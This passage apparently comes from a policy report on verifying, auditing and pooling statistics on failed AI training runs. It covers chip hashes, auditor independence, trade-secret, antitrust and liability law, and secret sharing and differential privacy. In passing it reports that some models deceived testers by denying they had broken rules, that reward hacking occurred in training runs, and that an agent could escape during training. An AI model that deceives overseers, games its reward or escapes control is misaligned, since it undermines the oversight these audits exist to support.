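*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally store a hash of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for each hash with a training transcript. The transcript would record the data, settings and checkpoints that produced the weights, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training on computers they trusted. A run the developer had left out would produce hashes that matched no transcript.

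Of the technical proposals, this one is the most relevant to failed runs, because a chip would store the same kind of hash whether the run succeeded or not. But it works better for large runs. Say that a developer has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 of them, so each chip has a 3% chance of selection. If a hidden run used 100 chips and left a hash on every one, the chance of finding it would be

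1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each chip had a 3% chance of exposing a hidden run, inspectors would have about a 22% chance of detecting a run on eight chips (1 − 0.97⁸). Many post-training experiments are small enough to escape detection. Such inspections would also require chips with secure logging, a reliable record of who owns them, and inspectors with considerable computing power of their own.

In theory, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a training run correctly without revealing the training data. Producing these proofs is still very slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving 2,000 steps would take about three weeks, and the smallest model in the sweep by Chambon and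 colleagues was 700 times larger than that image model.

In 2025, researchers looked for compromises that need less computation. *Verde*, by Arun and colleagues, has at least two parties carry out the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. The referee does very little work, but the training takes at least twice as much computation, and at least one of the parties has to be honest. The second party also needs the data and the reward, which a developer that wanted to keep a run private would be unlikely to share.

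*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers using cryptography and secure hardware to protect the evaluator as well as the developer. This would also matter in an audit of runs, because a developer that could see which outcomes the auditor was checking might alter those records first. In Apollo Research's simpler 2026 proposal, the outside evaluator writes instructions for a model that grades training data, and the developer runs them on its own computers and returns only the scores. An auditor could use this method to collect labels for thousands of runs without reading the records, but would need some other assurance that the developer had used the real ones.

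For the next few years, scheduler records and bills are probably a better basis for counting runs than any of these proofs. They already exist, they include small runs, and falsifying them would require several people to risk their jobs.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers currently choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing number may not be invited back. This would be a particular problem for failure rates, because the auditor has to make many small judgments about what counts as a failure. Slightly favoring the developer each time could change the reported rate considerably without any single judgment looking dishonest.

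Evaluators can partly reduce their dependence on developers by refusing payment. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either. Both still need the developer's permission to continue. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

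Under the Illinois law, developers hire their auditors and may pay them, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee auditing organizations, but developers would still choose among them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors can report much more accurately when the companies they audit don't hire or pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator on audits of industrial pollution. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories they visited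 reduced their emissions. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Random assignment would be harder in AI, where only a handful of organizations have the necessary skills. Rechecking is easier to copy. A second auditor could recode ten of the first auditor's 100 runs, and the first auditor would not know which ten.

### What the auditor would learn

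An auditor who can read a developer's complete run history knows which ideas the developer has tried and which failed. Competitors would value this knowledge highly, perhaps more than the recipe for the final model, because it would save them from repeating the failures.

Apollo Research distinguishes between two kinds of secret. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk. The developer can protect it by having the auditor work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Other secrets, such as a change to the algorithm that made training stable, fit into a sentence or two. Security systems can't stop an auditor from remembering these, so the developer has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement and whatever protection trade secret law provides.

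Run histories contain many secrets of the second kind, but auditors can do most of their work without seeing them. The person who checks that the list is complete needs only job numbers, times and processor-hours. The person who recodes outcomes needs training curves and test scores for the sampled runs, but often doesn't need the details of the reward. Someone has to read the full configuration only in disputed cases. The developer could also insist that the audit use runs that are a year old, as Apollo Research suggests for early trials of its own method, because the techniques in them would be less valuable.

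Developers may also reasonably worry about theft from the auditor. In an August 2026 update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor that held the run histories of several developers would be a more attractive target. The auditor could reduce the risk by leaving the records on the developers' premises and taking away only the counts.

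## What do developers risk by sharing, and what could change that?

Leaving the records on a developer's premises makes them harder to steal, but the developer may have other reasons not to share them. It bears the burden of disclosing its failed runs, while its competitors get much of the benefit. The records could also help a rival plan its next model or a plaintiff win a lawsuit. Other industries have found partial remedies for these problems, but nobody appears to have applied them to statistics on failed runs.

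### Why each developer may wait for the others

Suppose that two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to share their run histories. Each history is worth 4 units to the other developer, because it shows which methods to avoid. Sharing costs 2 units in staff time, legal risk and lost secrets. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
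| A withholds | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is 2 units better off withholding, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 units if both had shared. This is a free-rider problem, in which everyone prefers to benefit from someone else's contribution.

Repeated dealing can change the result. Imagine that the developers exchange records every year, and that either one stops for good if it catches the other sending a worthless record. Let δ be the chance that the arrangement otherwise lasts another year, and q the chance of catching a cheat in any one year. An honest developer can expect 2/(1 − δ) in total, and a cheat 4/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Honesty pays at least as well when

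δ(1 + q) ≥ 1

If δ is 0.9, the developers need at least an 11% chance per year of catching a cheat. Occasional audits might achieve that, but without them a developer could leave out its worst runs for years without being caught.

Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors may see the reports also helps, because a developer that withholds then gets 0 units instead of 4. But the rule can't limit who reads a published failure rate. It may also fail to attract the leading developer. If the weaker company's records are worth only 1 unit to the leader, the leader loses 1 unit a year even when both are honest, and repeating the exchange adds to the loss.

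A legal duty can get the leader to share too. Withholding saves either developer 2 units, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that. A fine of 10 units is enough if the chance of detection is 30%, but not if it is 10%.

These payoffs are invented. An open project such as Marin may gain from publishing its failures, but a company selling a closed model has less to gain.

### What a failure rate could reveal to a rival

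A bare percentage reveals little, since 25% could mean one failure in four runs or 100 in 400. The details that make the figure useful to researchers are also the ones that competitors would want:

| Information | What a rival could infer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly share of runs that failed | Roughly how reliable the developer's training is | Low |
| Number of runs and processor-hours | The scale of its experiments | Medium |
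| Start dates and model sizes | When a large model may be ready | High until the release |
| Training methods, with outcomes | Which methods it tried and abandoned | High |
| Full settings and engineers' explanations | How to reproduce a fix | Very high |

If a developer that normally starts 60 small runs a quarter switched to three very large ones, a rival might guess that a release was close and bring its own forward. Publishing the figures a year late would remove most of this risk.

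Information about abandoned methods stays valuable to rivals for longer. Suppose a developer reports that a certain kind of reward failed in 30 out of 30 runs, each the size of the larger runs by Chambon and colleagues. Assuming eight processors per node at $2.50 an hour each, a rival that avoided the method would save about $690,000. That is a small sum for a leading developer, but the rival would also save the weeks its engineers would have spent discovering that the method fails. Alternatively, the rival might see a promising idea that the first developer gave up too early.

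Some of the secrets belong to other companies. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, an account from the time of Meta's Llama 2 model, describes how a team at Hugging Face bought human feedback data that it intended to publish. Negotiations with the companies that sold the data slowed some releases and stopped others. Such contracts could also keep a developer from sharing a log in which it blamed a collapsed run on a supplier's faulty labels.

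### Trade secrets and public records

US trade secret law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, the definition includes the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

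A developer that publishes statistics on its failed runs loses trade secret protection for them. It normally keeps that protection if it shares them with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. But if the statistics leak, the developer might struggle to enforce its rights, because a rival that uses them to avoid a bad method leaves no copied product for a court to examine.

The 2016 law also protects employees who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government. An engineer who told a safety institute about an ordinary collapsed run would rarely qualify, because such a collapse is not in itself illegal.

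If a federal agency holds the reports, anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court interpreted this exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The exemption applies at least when a company customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. An earlier appeals court case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), is even more similar to sharing reports on failed runs, because the court let the nuclear regulator withhold safety reports that an industry body had given it voluntarily.

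A developer that reports to an agency such as CAISI has fairly good protection if the agency promises confidentiality at the start. The agency should also say then which totals it will publish, to avoid a dispute like the one over NASA's survey of pilots.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits for competition against the harm. Courts might condemn a pact to slow AI development without examining its effects. They would much more likely apply the rule of reason to a yearly exchange of failure rates, after which each developer still decides what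 to train.

Such an exchange could still weaken competition. A developer that knew its rivals' large runs were failing could delay its own model, or spend less on it, without fear of falling behind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats incident reports and model vulnerabilities as fairly safe subjects to discuss, and training investment, capabilities and release dates as riskier under antitrust law. Run statistics include both kinds of information. The share of runs that ended in reward hacking resembles information about a vulnerability, but the processor-hours used for each model size measure investment.

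Sending the data through a neutral third party does not remove the antitrust risk. In March 2026, the Justice Department intervened in a case in which turkey producers had allegedly exchanged confidential prices through a service called Agri Stats and used them to reduce supply, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The department took no position on who should win. In July, an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly fed current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures into shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A different appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled nonpublic information from competitors. EU officials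 can pursue an information exchange without proving a formal agreement.

These cases involve prices, which competitors can coordinate much more directly than failure rates. Old, aggregated statistics are safer still, and until 2023 US companies had a rule of thumb for them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had promised not to challenge surveys of prices and wages among healthcare providers, barring extraordinary circumstances, if:

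- a third party managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- each published statistic covered at least five providers, none of which supplied more than 25% of it by weight;
- nobody could identify an individual provider's figures.

Companies in all sectors relied on these "safety zones", according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors*. The Justice Department withdrew them in February 2023, calling them outdated, and the FTC did the same that July. METR's pilot had only four companies, so it would have failed the third condition anyway.

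In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department also withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They invited comments on possible new guidance until April 24, 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central, and they appear to have issued none by late November.

Officials have said that developers can cooperate on safety under existing antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the government was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity threat information to cover AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress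 and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Sharing failure statistics doesn't require a broad antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts surveyed opposed an exemption for AI safety, but many wanted more guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Developers could request a letter on a plan in which an independent body would collect year-old failure counts, publish only totals and never discuss future training. The request would test the department's position at little cost.

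A favorable letter would not stop private lawsuits, although a court might find it persuasive. On September 18, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements the companies' leaders made in support of pacing on September 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim may fail, but it shows that even limited contact between rivals can lead to a lawsuit.

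Congress could provide stronger protection. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption might cover an agent that escaped during training, but it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only learned to exploit flaws in its reward model.

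### Lawsuits and investors

A useful report on a failed run records what went wrong, when engineers noticed and which checks missed it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts to establish what a company knew and when. Suppose a developer's log shows reward hacking in 12 of 20 runs with one type of reward, and the developer releases a model from a later run that also showed it. Someone the model harmed would have a much stronger argument that the company should have expected trouble.

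A confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce the log. Having a lawyer commission the log may not protect it either. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside investigator's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The same reasoning would probably apply to a log that engineers fill in routinely.

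A company preparing to list its shares has a further concern, because investors who buy shares in the offering can sue it over an important false or misleading statement in its Form S-1, the document that describes the company to prospective investors. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic had filed a Form S-1 by late October 2026.

US securities rules don't specifically require companies to disclose the share of training runs that fail. Omitting the figure would matter mainly if it made another statement misleading. A company could face legal trouble if it called its training highly reliable while its log listed most large runs as failed. Saying that a problem "may" happen can also mislead investors if it already has. In 2021, an appeals court allowed a lawsuit over Alphabet's risk disclosures to proceed, partly because the company had discovered a privacy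 flaw and not told investors.

This gives companies a perverse reason not to calculate the rate, since executives can't misrepresent a number they have never seen. A standard definition of the rate would reduce the risk for companies that do calculate it. Without one, an investor who saw only the highest rate from the earlier example of 40 runs might sell for no good reason.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic were prepared to share

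OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, came close to letting each other test their models, but the access would have revealed almost nothing about failed runs. The Information first reported the proposed deal in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Under the reported terms, each company would have used the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that paying customers use, to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behavior. Neither would have kept the other's data, according to Mint.

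Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. Mint reported that the companies were still negotiating, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, said that the details could change. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the companies reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This is a secondhand report on an investment site, but The Information's headline also suggests that the talks were over.

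Ehsan suggests two obstacles that could have deterred the companies' lawyers, though nobody has shown that either ended the talks. The first is distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. That risk may be why the terms barred the companies from keeping data. The second is that written warnings could create legal liability. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

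The companies had done something similar in 2025. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests. So rivals will sometimes accept embarrassing findings about models they have already released. But the reported 2026 terms did not include the unreleased models, training records or abandoned checkpoints needed to estimate the failure rate.

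Developers also cooperate when they face a common threat. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together against Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A failed run, by contrast, is a loss for the company that had it and may benefit its rivals.

### Protecting candid reports

Hospitals face a similar conflict between learning from mistakes and defending against lawsuits. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send analyses of errors to certified patient safety organizations. Courts generally can't order the hospital or the organization to hand over these analyses, and plaintiffs generally can't use them as evidence. The organizations can combine reports from many hospitals and publish findings that don't identify anyone.

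The law does not cover a patient's original medical record, so a patient who sues can still find out what happened during an operation. A hospital also cannot withhold an existing document from a court by sending a copy to a safety organization. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that hospitals could not use the federal privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep.

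An equivalent for AI would protect the account a developer wrote for a safety institute, but courts could still obtain checkpoints, training curves and job records. The developer could then explain candidly why a run failed without creating new evidence against itself. The privilege would do little to make the figures complete, however. Joining a patient safety organization is voluntary, and many hospitals haven't done so.

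Supporters of broad immunity can argue that a narrow privilege is too weak. An engineer's first guess about what went wrong may be mistaken, and lawyers who fear how it will sound in court may tell the engineer not to write it down. If nobody writes the report, a future plaintiff can't use it either, so immunity would take nothing away from the plaintiff. This argument is most convincing for models that the developer deleted before anyone used them.

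The argument for immunity is much less convincing for models that reach the public. If a developer knew that a type of reward often led models to give dangerous advice and used it anyway, immunity could protect the developer from lawsuits by the people it harmed. Immunity would also weaken the developer's reason to fix the problem. Developers would be tempted to label ordinary engineering records as safety reports to keep them out of court.

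Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether a waiver from competition law would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. If incumbents shared their failures only among themselves, they could avoid years of wasted work while newcomers repeated the same mistakes.

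A limited safe harbor would avoid most of these problems. It could bar fines and lawsuits based on the report itself if the developer reported every run truthfully. It would not excuse harm caused by a released model or cover any agreement about future training. Smaller developers should be able to join on the same terms.

### Conditions and legal duties

Buyers could require an audit as well as registered runs, without waiting for a new law. Either requirement would work best if many large customers adopted it together, because a developer could ignore a single customer.

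Insurers pay for harm to customers and the public, so they would care more about reward hacking that the developer failed to notice than about crashes. They could offer lower premiums to developers with audited logs. A company that lied in its application would risk losing its cover, so it would have a reason to be accurate. But an insurer would normally keep the figures to itself.

The NeurIPS conference already asks authors, in a checklist they must submit with their papers, whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed ones. It could also ask how many runs they started and how many failed. Authors could easily answer if their software kept a log, but the requirement would not apply to companies that don't publish.

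Only a legal duty could cover every large developer. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that month. The draft would require audits twice a year and reports of critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, a developer that hid its runs for 100 days and had a 10% chance of being caught would face an expected penalty of $10 million. That might well exceed the cost of compiling a list of runs, but perhaps not the value of a secret training method.

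The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and accept independent verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that a revised outline from November 19 would generally let states enforce laws that protect the public at least as well as the federal rules. Congress has not passed the bill, and the published summaries do not mention a count of failed runs.

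Any such law should state in advance what the government will publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that a company had submitted to a regulator. It held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not for disclosing data the company submitted knowing the government could release it.

### Obstacles to each mechanism

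The remedies in the last column are adaptations, since developers have not tried any of them for failed runs.

| Mechanism | Why a developer might hold back | What it could expose | Main legal risk | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run registry | Rivals can hide their runs and look more efficient | Number, size and timing of runs | Public records requests, if an agency holds the entries | Buyers accept only models from registered runs, and the registry delays publication |
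| Standard failure log | Blame for engineers and managers | Abandoned methods and their faults | Plaintiffs obtain the log | A narrow privilege for reports, with original records still open to courts |
| Preregistration | A developer that sets strict targets looks worse than rivals that set none | Reward design and target scores | A missed target contradicts claims to investors | Hashed plans and minimum standards that apply to everyone |
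| Confidential reporting | Rivals can learn from the reports without contributing | Little, if the recipient keeps them secret | Competition law, if rivals exchange details | A recipient that can't impose fines, benefits for contributors only, and a business review letter |
| Independent audit | The auditor may find failures that rivals never have to disclose | Almost everything to the auditor, but little to rivals | Leaks of trade secrets, and use of the findings in court | A legal duty on all large developers, with confidentiality rules fixed in advance |

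## Can a pooled failure rate be published without exposing any developer?

A pooled failure rate is the total number of failures divided by the total number of runs over several developers. It can keep each developer's figures from the public, but keeping them from the other participants is harder. With only two participants it is impossible if they publish exact totals. No group of AI developers appears to have pooled its failed runs, so this example is invented:

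| Developer | Failed runs | Runs started | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| B | 30 | 120 | 25% |
| C | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Total | 45 | 220 | 20.5% |

The developers want to publish only the total in the bottom row. They can send their figures to a third party, or use cryptography to add them up without showing them to anyone. Either way, they can also add random noise to the total before publishing it.

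### A trusted third party

The simplest method is for each developer to send its counts of failures and runs to an organization that all three trust. The organization adds them up and publishes the total, 45 failures in 220 runs. It can also ask a developer about an odd figure and check that everyone used the same definition of failure. But it then holds all three developers' figures, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

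US airlines pool much more detailed data in this way through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program that began in 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, acts as the trusted third party. According to NBAA, the trade association for US business aviation, MITRE removes identifying details from the data before combining them. A board of government and industry members authorizes the analyses, and ASIAS shares the results with participants.

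ASIAS can search millions of flight data records as well as written reports. Because flight data include uneventful flights, they can supply the denominator missing from the voluntary reports NASA collects. The program completed its first study, on cockpit warnings about nearby terrain, in 2008. The next year, a safety team drew on the program's analysis to adopt three measures to prevent planes from flying into the ground. The first benchmarks date from 2010, according to ASIAS's *About* page. They let an airline compare its own safety performance with a combined figure that does not identify any other airline.

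ASIAS gives its benchmarks to participants through an online portal, so it is a better precedent for getting competitors to pool data than for publishing a rate. An AI version could still show developer A that its 15% failure rate was below the pooled 20.5%, even if neither figure was made public.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Finding a third party to hold the data can be difficult. In 2013, Boston's city government wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women using employers' payroll data. Local businesses supported the idea but worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over the data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizations approached to hold it also feared lawsuits. Boston University suggested secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several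 parties' data without revealing that data.

One such method, additive secret sharing, uses only simple arithmetic. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two developers. Everyone agrees to keep only the last three digits of any sum. Developer A, which had 6 failures, picks 412 and 871 at random. It then chooses 723 as the third part so that the total, 2,006, ends in 006.

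| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 6 failures | 412 | 871 | 723 | 2,006 | 006 |
| B's 30 failures | 155 | 640 | 235 | 1,030 | 030 |
| C's 9 failures | 938 | 207 | 864 | 2,009 | 009 |
| Last three digits of each column's sum | 505 | 718 | 822 | 2,045 | 045 |

Each developer adds the parts it holds and announces only the last three digits of the sum. The announced numbers are 505, 718 and 822, which add up to 2,045. The last three digits give the total, 45 failures. The part that B received from A, 871, was equally likely whether A had no failures or 40. The developers then do the same with their numbers of runs and get 220.

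The Boston study used a variant that employers could run in a web browser. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The browser adds a random number, called a mask, to the employer's figure. The university receives the masked figures and adds them up. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, decrypts the masks and subtracts their sum from the university's total. Neither organization can see an individual employer's payroll unless the two collude, which would expose both to legal liability.

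The 2017 calculation covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the area's workforce. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, reports that for every dollar earned by a white man, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The study is repeated every two years. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2025) reports that the overall gap between men and women fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Each company also learns privately how it ranks against the others.

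The project took two years to reach its first calculation, partly because the university had to persuade companies that were nervous about using a new technology on their payrolls. AI developers employ plenty of people who could check the mathematics, so they would probably need less persuading about the method, though they might need more about the result.

### What a participant can work out from the total

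Secret sharing protects the numbers during the calculation, but every participant can compare the answer with its own figures. Developer A subtracts its 6 failures from 45 and its 40 runs from 220:

45 − 6 = 39 failures, and 220 − 40 = 180 runs

A now knows that B and C together had a failure rate of 21.7%, but not how the 39 failures were divided between them. If C had not taken part, the published total would have been 36 failures in 160 runs, and A could have worked out that B had exactly 30 failures in 120 runs.

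Publishing only the percentage would not help much. Even if A knew only that the total number of runs was between 150 and 400, it could calculate that its rivals' combined rate was between 21.1% and 22.4%.

Two participants, such as A and C, can also combine their figures and subtract them from the pooled total to get B's. A withdrawal can expose a participant's figures without any collusion. If the group publishes 45 failures in 220 runs, and then C leaves and the others reissue the figure as 36 in 160, anyone who reads both can work out that C had 9 in 60. The group should therefore publish one total for each period and never reissue it with different members.

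*Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measures how much a published average salary reveals about one contributor. This depends on the number of bystanders, meaning participants who are neither the target nor working with the attacker. With at least five bystanders, the attacker's uncertainty about the target's salary, measured as entropy, falls by less than 5%. Limiting the fall to 1% requires 24 bystanders.

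Those percentages are for salaries, but a simpler calculation gives an idea of the risk for failure counts. If every developer's count follows a normal distribution with the same spread, the standard deviation of an attacker's estimate of a rival's count shrinks by a factor of

√(n / (n + 1))

where n is the number of bystanders. With three developers there is one bystander, and the attacker's estimate becomes 29% tighter. With seven developers there are five, and it becomes 9% tighter. Boston's system required at least five contributors before it would calculate anything, the same minimum as in the withdrawn antitrust safety zones.

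Extra statistics make matters worse, because each gives a participant another equation. Suppose that the three developers also publish the sum of their failure rates, 55, and the sum of the squares of those rates, 1,075, so that readers can calculate how much the rates vary. Developer A removes its own rate of 15. If x and y are its rivals' rates,

x + y = 40 and x² + y² = 850

The only solution is that the two rivals have failure rates of 15% and 25%. A already knows that they had 39 failures in 180 runs between them, so the rival with the 25% rate must have had 120 runs and the other 60. If A also knows which rival trains more, it can reconstruct the whole table.

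The same problem affects SCRAM, an MIT platform on which companies pool encrypted data about cyberattacks. Its first calculation combined 50 security incidents at seven large companies and identified the kinds of security failure that had cost the most, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Each company had to use its secret key to help decrypt the combined result. Yet Magrefty found in *Advancing SCRAM* that the combined results could reveal sensitive information about individual companies.

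### The cost of adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a published total, including a participant that subtracts its own figures. Whoever calculates the total adds a random number to it before publication. The developers first decide what the noise should hide, such as the outcome of one run or everything one developer contributed. If D and D′ are two sets of records that differ only in that item, then for any set S of possible published results,

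P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

A smaller privacy parameter ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, changing the hidden item can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A common way to meet this condition is the Laplace mechanism, which draws the noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, as NIST's *Laplace mechanism* entry describes. The noise has a standard deviation of

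√2 × Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that the hidden item could change the total. The two choices have very different costs when ε is 1:

| What the noise hides | Δ | Standard deviation | Published total, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular run failed | 1 | 1.4 | 42 to 48 |
| One developer's contribution of up to 120 failures | 120 | 170 | −315 to 405 |

Hiding one run barely reduces the accuracy of the published rate, which would normally be between 19% and 22%. But it gives the developers little of the protection they want, because Developer A could still estimate that its rivals had about 39 failures combined, give or take three. If there were only two participants, Developer A could estimate the other's count almost as precisely.

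Hiding a developer's entire contribution makes the total useless. The standard deviation of the noise is nearly four times the 45 failures, so the published number could easily be negative. Raising ε to 10 would cut the standard deviation to 17, but a result could then be up to 22,000 times as likely under one set of figures as under another, so the guarantee would offer little privacy. The calculation also assumes that the number of runs is public. If it is secret, noise must be added to it too.

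More participants would help, because the noise stays the same size while the total grows. The pool would need about 8,500 runs, or 71 developers of B's size, to reduce the noise's standard deviation to two percentage points of the failure rate. Differential privacy is more practical for organizations such as the US Census Bureau, which NIST lists among its users, because one person is a tiny part of a national total. When the pool has only a few AI developers, each is a large part of the total, and no choice of noise can both hide a developer's contribution and keep the total accurate.

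### False figures and mismatched definitions

If B reports 10 failures instead of 30, the pooled rate falls from 20.5% to 11.4%. Under secret sharing, nobody else can see B's figure or question it. B can still work out its rivals' total after lying, because subtracting its false 10 from the false total of 25 correctly gives 15. Baccarini and colleagues proved that what a participant can learn from a sum does not depend on the number it enters. Cryptography can't prevent false reports, so someone such as an auditor would have to check the inputs.

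Honest mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody can see the entries. Boston's software warned employers about suspicious values and let them resubmit until the session closed. Similar software for failed runs could reject an entry with more failures than runs. But it would probably accept 3 failures in 120 runs from a developer that meant to enter 30 failures, and the pooled rate would then be 8.2%.

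In 2018, nine Boston companies used an adapted version of the system to pool figures on their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure was above the software's maximum of about 4.3 billion. The researchers raised the limit midway without seeing the figure, although they learned that it was above the old limit. Lapets and colleagues warn that recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible.

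Developers can also enter accurate numbers that are based on different definitions of failure. Suppose 18 of B's 30 failures were crashes, while A and C didn't count crashes. By A and C's definition, B had only 12 failures, and the pooled rate was 27/220 = 12.3%. The published rate of 20.5% would be calculated correctly but would mix the two definitions.

The developers could add up each kind of failure separately, using the categories of a shared failure log. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues did something similar with 25 firms in *Mind the Gap*. The firms used a platform called SCRAM to report how many times each of 22 security measures had failed and led to a loss, and the platform returned only the totals. The same method would work well for training failures if enough developers took part. With three developers, the totals would often be small enough to trace. If the total for a rare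 kind of failure were one, and A and B had none, both would know that it happened at C.

### When a range is better than an average

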